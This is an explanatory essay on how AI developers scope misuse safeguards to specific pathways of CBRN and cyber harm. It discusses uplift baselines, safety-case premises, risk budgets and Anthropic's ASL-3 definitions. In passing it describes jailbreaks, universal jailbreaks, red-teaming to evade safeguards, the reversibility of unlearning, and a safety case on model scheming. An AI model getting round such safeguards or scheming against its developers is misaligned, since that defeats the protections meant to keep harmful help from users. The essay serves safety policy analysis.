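# Limiting AI misuse restrictions to specific pathways of harm

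## Why restrictions are aimed at pathways and not whole fields

Companies that develop large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting harmful help from those models. Some safeguards address common abuse such as fraud. Others address rare but potentially enormous harms, chiefly major cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The limits on weapons tend to be much narrower than the fields they belong to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on protections that it described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) as "narrowly focused" on certain CBRN tasks. These protections did not restrict the rest of chemistry and biology.

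### Dual use

Restrictions are narrow because the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, a problem known as dual use. Somebody designing a vaccine has to know how a virus is built, how it spreads between people and which parts of it the immune system recognises. A person hoping to start an outbreak would want much of the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, uses vaccine work to illustrate why developers struggle to remove dangerous biological knowledge without damaging useful knowledge.

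Blocking the whole field would stop a would-be attacker's questions, but also those of students, doctors and researchers, who make up almost everyone asking. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist whose laboratory took up a Nigerian government call for vaccine research describes turning to three AI systems for guidance, and then asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict attempts to prevent disease. One person's account can't show how often this happens. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) points out that a legitimate scientist and a weapon-maker could ask many of the same questions, so a stricter filter blocks more real research and a looser one lets more danger through. Specialists call the first error over-refusal, meaning that a model turns down a harmless request because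 it resembles a harmful one.

Restrictions can block part of a field and leave the rest open. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has built a refusal test called BioTIER that sorts biology questions by who should get an answer. According to *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models should refuse some questions from everyone, answer others only for verified researchers, and always answer a large group that includes harmless questions close to risky topics. A ban on the whole field would block that last group too. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the test, says that most existing benchmarks don't separate catastrophic risks from dual-use research or benign knowledge.

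### From harm class to pathway

Developers can narrow a restriction by sorting questions, but they more often start from the harm and work backwards. "Biological weapons" is a harm class, a broad category that includes many different pathways. A pathway is one route to harm, defined by who acts, what they aim to do, which steps they take and where the model helps. In one pathway, a person with a single college biology course tries to reproduce something already known and relies on a chatbot for weeks of coaching. In another, a trained team with a well-equipped laboratory wants to make something new and uses the model to analyse data.

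Each of the four can change the risk. On the actor, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that novices and experts alike can cause biological harm without AI, and that adding AI changes the picture differently from one misuse scenario to the next. On the steps, a Frontier Model Forum brief on safety testing divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages, running from the first idea to efforts to amplify the effects of an attack. A model may be a great help at one stage and nearly useless at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes just such a gap, with large uplift in information, a substantial amount in design, and low and uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps. (Uplift, roughly, is what the model adds; the exact meaning comes below.)

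A model could become dangerous without making scientific discoveries, by making existing tools easier to use. Most people can't use the many specialised biological programs now available, because they require programming skill and a sense of which tool suits which problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) observes that a model could lower that barrier without advancing biology.

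One reason for a developer to restrict only some pathways is that the stakes differ. Anthropic gives two reasons for starting with biology: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardised materials and equipment have reduced some of the practical obstacles to carrying one out. Restrictions would also affect legitimate users to different degrees, since some pathways involve questions that thousands of them ask every day, while others need a long and fairly distinctive series of requests. On some pathways, the model may contribute so little that restricting it would achieve nothing.

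The danger within a field may not be concentrated in one pathway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) split cyber harm into nine scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of them. The increase was not consistently larger for either low-skilled or highly skilled attackers. It came from more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage, in a mix that varied by scenario. The paper warns against relying on its exact numbers, but the pattern suggests that restricting a single cyber pathway may not be enough.

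### Uplift, and compared with what?

Judging whether a model contributes anything on a pathway requires comparing how people do with and without it. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a thought experiment in which a number of people get money, a laboratory and three months to complete a demanding biological project. Half of them have AI mentors and half can only look things up on the internet. If most people in both groups succeeded, that would be alarming news about biology, but the AI would not be making the difference, and adding safeguards to it would probably not reduce the risk.

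Uplift is the name for that difference: what access to a model adds to a person's ability, compared with the tools the person would otherwise have. It is a counterfactual quantity, because one half of the comparison is a world in which the person lacks the model. Researchers put numbers on it in at least two ways. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, subtract:

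uplift = risk with the AI assistant deployed − risk without it

Risk here means expected damage over a year, so it accounts for how many people try and how much harm each success does. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) instead divide how well people perform a task with the model by how well they perform without it, using ordinary tools such as web search. A result of 1 means the model adds nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people score zero without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable.

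The ratio and the difference can rank two increases in opposite orders. Going from one success in a million attempts to five is a fivefold increase, but it adds only four successes per million attempts. Going from 20 successes in a hundred attempts to 40 adds 20 per hundred, though the rate only doubles.

Both measures also depend on the baseline, the "without" side of the comparison, and developers use very different baselines. In an invented example, out of 100 untrained people attempting a task, 10 succeed with a search engine, 25 with a search engine and the AI models of a few years ago, 38 with the best rival model on the market today, and 40 with the new model under test. The same model's uplift is then 30, 15 or 2 people, depending on the baseline.

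The search-engine baseline is the most common one in experiments. In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined uplift relative to public tools and gave their comparison group internet access through a traditional search engine. This baseline captures everything AI assistance contributes, so it overstates what one more model adds if people can already use a dozen others.

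An older-model baseline compares a model with the technology available at some earlier date, or with the developer's own previous release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* counts a world with only 2023-level technology as "pre-AI", and contrasts it with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers don't consistently say which of the two they use.

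The third option, comparison with other current models, appeals especially to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The argument runs that a model which only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds very little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes it, while conceding that most evaluations still don't measure against such baselines systematically. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the reasoning in use. The company rated its open-weight model Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it does not materially expand the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models. On a 100-question test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, where 31% is already enough to beat the median expert. Against the experts that looks formidable. But the next-best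 model scored 60.7%, and three more scored 60%. (These are test scores and don't measure uplift, but the choice of baseline does the same thing to them.)

Comparing each new model with its rivals can miss a rise in total risk. If every new model adds two successes per hundred over the last one, no single release looks serious, but ten releases add twenty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, and a worse one for open-weight models, because a developer can't take them back after release.

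*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks as of October 2025 and found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company could therefore lower its own safeguards once a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. The researchers remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept that argument. A developer's claim that a pathway carries no serious added risk means little unless the developer also states the baseline. If the baseline is rivals' models, a pathway can stop counting as a concern even though it is more dangerous than it was three years earlier.

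### Three kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, usually without human participants and often with a fixed set of questions. Testers commonly run it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusals or filters, so that the score reflects the model's full ability. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from below expert level to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test. Such tests are cheap to repeat and easy to compare across models, but they don't show whether a person could put the answers to use.

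An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task by giving two groups the same task and only one group the model. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons acquisition process. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups using Claude 4 models scored much higher, with substantially fewer critical failures. A written plan is still some way from being carried out, and Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies.

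Neither method shows how hard it is to get harmful help from the model the public uses. Developers test this by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to obtain such help in order to find and measure weaknesses in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating the effort required by recording how long each red-team member spends and how many harmful requests they get fulfilled. Many exercises don't go that far. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming typically ends as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. A weak safeguard is a small problem if the help it lets through is of little use, and red-teaming alone can't show whether that is the case.

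### Two families of restriction

Once a developer has picked a pathway to restrict, it can withhold an ability the model has or keep the model from acquiring that ability.

Most of the restrictions users run into are forms of withholding. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. They can also reserve some abilities for people whose identity and work they have verified. The main advantage of withholding is flexibility, since a vetted vaccine researcher can get an answer that an anonymous user can't. The drawback is that the model still has the ability, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. Classifiers and identity checks also run on the developer's own systems, so they don't apply to a model that people download and run themselves.

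Developers can try to keep a model from acquiring an ability by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, or they can try to remove specific knowledge afterwards, a technique called unlearning. This looks more robust, since a model can't output information it doesn't contain, but the Frontier Model Forum lists several difficulties. The missing knowledge may be inferable from harmless material the model was trained on, and unlearning may be reversible with fairly modest effort. Dual use also remains a problem, because removing knowledge from the model withholds it from vaccine researchers too, whatever their credentials.

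### The scoping claim

A narrow restriction rests on a scoping claim, which is the claim that a model can add serious risk within a harm class only by helping a stated kind of actor along a stated pathway. In the version that Clymer and colleagues use, the AI assistant cannot pose risks in some class X except by helping novices along some pathway Y, where a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If X is biological weapons and Y is long-running help with one kind of project, the developer has a reason to tightly restrict help with that kind of project and leave the rest of biology open. The scoping claim is one premise in a longer formal argument about safety, and developers' own policies define the actor and the pathway in different ways.

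The word "only" makes the scoping claim hard to establish. Showing that a model helps novices along pathway Y is fairly straightforward, at least in principle. But the claim also requires that the model gives no serious help to anyone else by any other route, including routes nobody has thought to test.

Three questions follow. The first is whether the claim is true. Capability evaluations and uplift studies can help answer this, provided they cover other pathways as well as the chosen one. The second is whether the developer can close the pathway to people who are trying to get through without shutting out legitimate users doing closely related work. The third is how much residual risk remains, both from misuse that gets past the restrictions and from the pathways the developer chose to leave open.

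## The claim that one pathway carries the risk

The most explicit published version of the scoping claim is a numbered premise in an example safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025, which covers misuse of an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Clymer's team came from Redwood Research (an AI safety non-profit), MATS (a training programme for safety researchers), MIT and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models).

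The developer in their example is hypothetical. Without safeguards, its assistant gives meaningful help along one pathway to large-scale harm, and the developer wants to show that it can release the assistant with safeguards. The argument has a conclusion, C0, and three premises:

- **C0:** The assistant does not raise risk in harm class X above a threshold T.
- **C1:** The assistant can raise risk in class X above T only through pathway Y.
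- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the assistant will not raise risk above T through pathway Y.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is deployed.

C1 is the scoping claim. T is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. In pathway Y, a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with the assistant's help.

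Clymer and colleagues word C1 in two ways. In their summary, the assistant must add no risk outside Y. In the full argument, given above, it may add some risk elsewhere, as long as only Y can take the risk past the threshold. A capable general-purpose model is unlikely to meet the zero-risk wording, since a model that explains biology well will probably help somebody a little on almost any biological pathway. Developers will therefore usually have to defend the threshold wording, which causes a problem with the arithmetic, as shown below.

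The example is a template, and companies have only partly followed it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun exploring documents modelled on safety cases. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards, but "not a full valid safety case".

### Evidence of absence

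The full argument lists seventeen items of evidence for C2 and one for C1, "Expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results." Several of the items for C2 concern the red team: the developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. Others concern whether the test requests resemble a real attacker's, and whether the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

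This gap is understandable, because Clymer and colleagues set out to show how a developer could evaluate safeguards, and they leave threat modelling, the work of identifying routes to harm, to specialists in each field. But a developer who copied the template would copy the gap too. Threat modelling as they describe it narrows a broad category to the most plausible routes, while C1 requires Y to be the only route that matters.

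That makes C1 a claim about every other pathway, and the support for it has to be evidence of absence. Somebody has to look for serious help on those pathways, using tests sensitive enough to detect it, and find nothing. How much that "nothing" is worth depends on how thorough the search was. (What capability evaluations can and can't detect is a subject of its own, taken up later.)

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, complain more broadly that AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. They say this justification would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. For C1, this suggests looking at how the developer built the model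 for a reason to expect little help on the other pathways, such as training data that left out the relevant material. Poor test scores would then confirm that expectation, and the case wouldn't rest on them alone.

It also matters who looks for other pathways. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers writing their own cases are prone to motivated reasoning, and that confirmation bias could lead them to choose test tasks less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. With C1, the developer has an incentive to overlook other pathways, because it has to restrict each additional one the experts find.

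### Inability, safeguards and resilience

The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if nobody restrains it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one for a system in widespread use, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked one out in detail for cyberattacks.

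Under the Goemans template, the developer begins by listing risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity, and sets a threshold based on how well people of different skill levels do on them. One claim in the template is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then has to show that the tasks are realistic and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out everything the model can do.

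Clymer and colleagues say that their developer can't make an inability case, because its assistant does help along Y. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates inability cases, for models that lack a dangerous capability, from cases based on mitigations, for models that have it. A developer who relies on a scoping claim makes both kinds of case, arguing from safeguards on pathway Y and, through C1, from limited ability on all the other pathways. C1 should therefore be supported by the sort of evidence the Goemans template requires, gathered for each of those other pathways. A single expert assessment is much less than that.

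One labour-saving step in the Goemans template is also less useful here. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model can't help with those, it probably isn't dangerous elsewhere. But a developer making a scoping claim has already found that the model helps with some pathway, so it can't argue that the model fails everywhere. It has to test each remaining pathway directly, unless that pathway is clearly harder than one on which the model has already failed.

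A developer could also concede that some people will misuse the model, but argue that society can absorb the misuse because better defences will make attacks fail more often or do less damage. Defenders might, for example, use AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This argument doesn't need C1, although the defences still have to match the attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the example case, mentions inability and resilience as alternatives to it. The Frontier Model Forum, writing about biological misuse, treats society-wide measures as a complement to technical safeguards.

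### One risk budget for all the pathways

The conclusion may be false even if the developer proves C1, C2 and C3. Suppose T is 1.0, in some unit of expected yearly harm, and class X contains five pathways. Without safeguards, the model adds 3.0 through Y and 0.2 through each of the other four. Safeguards cut the harm through Y to 0.4.

C1 is true in its threshold wording. The other four pathways add only 0.8 even when taken together, so the model can't exceed 1.0 without Y. C2 is true as well, because 0.4 is below 1.0. Assume that the safeguards stay in place, so that C3 is also true. The total is still

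0.4 + (4 × 0.2) = 1.2

which is above the threshold, and C0 is false.

The error lies in letting pathway Y use up the whole of T. All the pathways draw on one risk budget, and Y can have only what the others leave over:

risk through Y after safeguards ≤ T − risk through all other pathways

In the example, the budget is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The safeguards let through 0.4, which seemed well below the limit of 1.0 but is twice the budget. Six minor pathways instead of four would add 1.2 in total, so no safeguard on Y could bring the total below T, even though each minor pathway would still look harmless by itself.

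The zero-risk wording of C1 avoids this because it leaves the entire budget to Y, but that premise is very hard to believe. A weaker premise is easier to believe, but it supports the conclusion only if the developer also estimates the risk from everything outside Y. Clymer and colleagues build a quantitative model of uplift, but it estimates the harm from one pathway, and they compare that estimate with T without including the other pathways.

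*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does measure uplift on each pathway as a difference in expected harm and sum the results. In its illustrative estimate for cyber risk, about 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill, high-volume activity such as phishing and commodity malware. The inputs are the researchers' own rough assumptions, and they say the large share for this activity is a modelling choice, so the percentage isn't an empirical finding. It still shows how a total can consist mostly of events that nobody would call catastrophic. Whether such events count depends on what T measures. The example safety case defines T as a yearly expected total, so they count in full. They might never count under California's SB-53, an AI safety law whose trigger is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

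Before the example case appeared, Goemans and colleagues had noted that a complete safety case, covering cyber, CBRN and other domains, would need a separate claim that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable in total. They expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to support this claim. In their own small worked example, they assume in a footnote that it holds.

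Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real model from the companies' published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found that none of the companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. The review covered only the frameworks, so companies may have estimates they keep private or publish elsewhere.

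### Whether blocked users switch pathways

Total expected harm is the sum of the expected harms from each pathway, whether or not the pathways influence one another. But restricting one pathway could change the expected harm from the others, because a person who can't get help with pathway Y might try a different one.

The uplift model in the example case does not account for novices changing their plans when safeguards block them. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts per year. They also assume that novices who run into safeguards keep making the same requests in the same order but take longer, so a blocked novice either continues or runs out of patience. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that all can be made conservative.

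In the invented example, the safeguards removed 2.6 units of harm from pathway Y. If a tenth of that reappeared on the other four pathways, their combined contribution would rise from 0.8 to 1.06, which is over the threshold even without Y. The total would be 1.46. This effect is reasoned, not measured, and the real one could be much smaller. People would be more likely to switch pathways if they wanted to cause harm and cared little about the means, and if the alternatives required similar skills. They would be less likely to switch if Y were the only pathway a novice could hope to complete. If C1 were true in its zero-risk wording, switching wouldn't add to the model's contribution, because the model wouldn't help the people who switched.

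Tests that a developer ran before adding the restriction can't settle the matter. They may show how much the model could help on each pathway, but not how many people will attempt each one after Y becomes difficult.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also treats pathways as separate, for the sake of transparency, and lists this among its limitations. One crime can feed another, as when stolen passwords lead to a ransomware attack. The paper recommends that a mature model map these dependencies explicitly. It also gives a formula for a step that a person can complete by more than one route. With two routes, it is

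chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success by each route. If both are 10%, the chance of completing the step is 19%. A restriction that cuts one of them to 2% brings the overall chance down to 11.8%. So an 80% reduction on the restricted route becomes a reduction of about 38% for the step. Experts disagree about how many real steps in biology have substitutes like this.

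### Whether the list of pathways is complete

All of these sums assume that the developer knows what the pathways are. A list can be too short because it considers too few kinds of people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how AI might benefit different actors in different ways. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. Insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group. A developer making a scoping claim about novices needs those separate results to rule out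 the other groups.

Developers fix the list of pathways early. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, proposes a five-step process on which Clymer and colleagues built their example. In step one, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the threat actors and any assumptions. It then plans the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, schedules regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough. In these later steps, the developer measures the safeguards against the requirement from step one, so if it overlooked a pathway there, it could carry out the other four steps perfectly and never test that pathway.

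Some pathways can't be listed yet. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which developers can list from experience, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. They point out that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Even the conventional list may have gaps, since governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. C1 in the example case also lacks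 such an argument.

An outside review of a different safety case shows how a premise that harm requires one particular route can fail. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. One premise was that a model would need awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers working about a day a week for three months drew up their own list of routes to harm and found two counterexamples in business history. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost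 over $460 million. Both were human errors that involved no stealth. They don't show that Gemini could have caused such damage, but they undercut the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

The reviewers recommend that anyone assessing a safety case make an independent list of pathways and compare it with the developer's. This seems the most useful single check on C1, because one credible pathway missing from the developer's list would reopen the claim. Companies' own policies offer little reassurance that no pathway is missing. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks between 0 and 10% for committing to a process that would uncover previously unknown risks. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

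A complete list can also go out of date. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, affect biological risk through many more channels than earlier accounts recognised. In the example case, the developer tests its safeguards continuously after release, but its stated procedures require dangerous capability evaluations only before release. Clymer and colleagues do advise developers to keep updating their threat models. C1 would be stronger if it included a schedule for retesting the other pathways and named the changes, such as new tools, that should prompt an earlier retest.

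### Where the example case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is harder to make for some threats, such as a class of harm with many routes, because the developer struggles to put together test requests that represent every route. They suggest choosing a stand-in that is especially easy or especially close to harmless use, so that if people can't get help with that, they probably can't get help with the rest. This suggestion is about the test requests, but having many routes also makes C1 harder to support.

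The safeguards are also less effective against harms that need only a few requests. They work largely by making each harmful answer take more time and effort to get, which adds up over a long project but adds little for someone who needs three answers.

The speed of an attack matters for a similar reason. The hypothetical developer gives itself a month to correct a deployment once it sees risk rising towards the threshold. A month may be enough if an attempt takes a novice several months, but it's far too long if someone who gets past the safeguards can cause large-scale harm within days. The paper leaves fast-moving threats as an open problem.

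Sustained coaching of a novice is slow and takes many requests, so it suits this method well. But C1 has to rule out serious help on pathways that are quick or need few requests. If C1 is wrong about one of those, the developer can't reuse the C2 argument for it, because the safeguards and response times behind C2 were designed for slower harm.

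## How developers define the actor and the pathway

Whether a scoping claim is true depends on how the developer defines the actor and the pathway. The fullest public example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, and the companion *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that they are sufficient. Anthropic activated them without having established that Opus 4 needed them, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests and the company could no longer rule out the need.

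These documents describe an actor who has a basic scientific or technical education, wants a CBRN weapon, and asks the model dozens of questions over weeks or months. Each of these criteria excludes some people who come close to meeting it.

### Skill, money and numbers

The ASL-3 capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the stronger safeguards apply, concerned "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic gave the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), which covers both a biology graduate and a software engineer who last studied biology at school.

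Other definitions use different criteria. Clymer and colleagues combine little or no relevant experience with a budget under $30,000. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of coursework, which excludes people who couldn't follow the model's advice at all as well as people who hardly need it.

Three hypothetical people show how the definitions differ: a history graduate with $5,000, a final-year biology student with $5,000 and some laboratory experience, and a software engineer with $200,000. Anthropic's wording covers the engineer and, allowing for the few months before graduation, the student. It doesn't cover the historian, although a model that could guide a historian could presumably guide the other two. The definition in Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers the historian and excludes the engineer, who has too much money. Whether it covers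 the student is unclear, because laboratory time is relevant experience. A rule based only on coursework might exclude both the historian, who has studied too little biology, and the student, who has studied too much.

How a developer defines a novice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that two matched groups attempt a task, one with the model and one without, and that each contains 60 people with no biology training and 40 biology students. Without the model, 2 of the untrained people and 8 of the students succeed. With the model, 4 of the untrained people and 20 of the students succeed. If only the untrained people count as novices, the model raises the novice success rate by about 3 percentage points. If the students count too, the rise is 14 points. A developer with a limit of 10 points would therefore restrict the model only if it counted the students as novices.

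Teams are harder to classify than individuals. Anthropic's threshold covers groups with basic backgrounds, but it doesn't specify how to treat a group whose members differ. A team of four with $100,000 might include one trained microbiologist and three people who have never worked in a laboratory. Those three fit the description, but the microbiologist may be the reason the team could succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a separate category for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The team of four fits neither category, because the microbiologist has more than a basic background and the team has too little money to count as well-resourced.

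This gap matters more for testing than for safeguards. A classifier screens requests without information about users' qualifications, so it may well stop the microbiologist too. But a developer that tests only novices and well-funded experts won't learn how much its model helps a mixed team. Developers can partly address this by labeling test questions by who would plausibly ask them. *BioTIER*, from researchers at SecureBio, gives each of its 542 prompts a presumed skill level of low, medium or high. A developer can then check whether its model refuses the prompts assigned to the group it meant to stop, though a trained person can always write like a beginner.

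### Which harms, and how large

The ASL-3 threshold covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers that Anthropic first ran on Opus 4 targeted only biological ones. The company was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other types. A chemistry student asking for help with a chemical weapon therefore fell under the threshold but didn't face the classifiers, which were the strongest safeguard, and had to get past only the model's ordinary refusal training. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its weapons thresholds, leaving chemical and biological ones.

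Cyberattacks were outside ASL-3 from the start. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) listed cyber operations among the abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for them.

The size of the harm is often the vaguest part of a definition. Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" but gives no number of deaths for its novice threshold. According to a footnote, catastrophic risk generally refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For new kinds of weapon, the company uses consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse as a benchmark.

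OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB-53 sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, and would probably fall well short of what Anthropic means by catastrophic. A scoping claim could be true for mass-casualty attacks but false for attacks on that smaller scale, because a novice could probably carry out more of the pathways to them.

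### How much of the work, over how long

Anthropic worded the ASL-3 threshold in two ways. Its formal definition in May 2025 referred to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Elsewhere in the same documents, and in the 2024 and 2026 policies, it uses "create/obtain and deploy". Under a literal reading, a model that helps a great deal with only one stage meets the first definition but not the second. Anthropic doesn't comment on the difference, but its description of the safeguards matches the second definition. It says they aim to stop the model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows".

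Anthropic based the long timescale on consultations with outside experts: the firm Deloitte, SecureBio and participants in a Frontier Model Forum workshop. They described the relevant processes as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up by one or more bottlenecks. Anthropic concluded that most of the ways a model could add to the risk involve long projects with repeated requests for help.

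A borderline case is a novice who gets a complete plan from the model in one afternoon and spends the next six months carrying it out alone. Anthropic raises this possibility but says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely it is. It expects that anyone with months to spend would get far more from continuing advice than from one session, so it "provisionally excluded" threats without sustained interaction from its main analysis. Nine months later, in a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic repeated both the assumption and the uncertainty and cited no new evidence on the point.

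AI agents make the length of an interaction harder to define. Dozens of queries is a sensible measure for a person chatting with a model, but a novice might give an agent one instruction and leave it to work for days. Counting messages would then understate how much help the novice received.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.) Nobody steered the model once a run began. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it doesn't show what a novice with a small budget could do. OpenAI also said it had no threshold yet for concerning uplift.

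### What Anthropic excluded, and its reading of the standard

The ASL-3 measures weren't aimed at short interactions, or at stopping people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known chemical weapon. Anthropic reasoned that isolated facts don't get a novice through a long, failure-prone process. The measures also didn't target every jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards). Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field, because a person who needs help for months needs a method that keeps working. The company acknowledged that its protection was weaker against routes to CBRN weapons it hadn't focused on. It believed these routes were less likely, but said it wasn't certain of this.

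Anthropic's policy required safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, but did not say how robust. Anthropic interpreted this as a requirement to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

The company considered stricter readings of its commitment, under which it would have to guard against every path or stop every attempt, and gave several reasons for rejecting them. The policy provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which implies that some defences will fail. Nobody can put a well-founded number on the risk, so the company had no quantitative target. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, so closing off that route addressed "by far the clearest and most compelling avenue" to catastrophic misuse. The company also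 argued that the drawbacks of stricter measures would outweigh their benefits.

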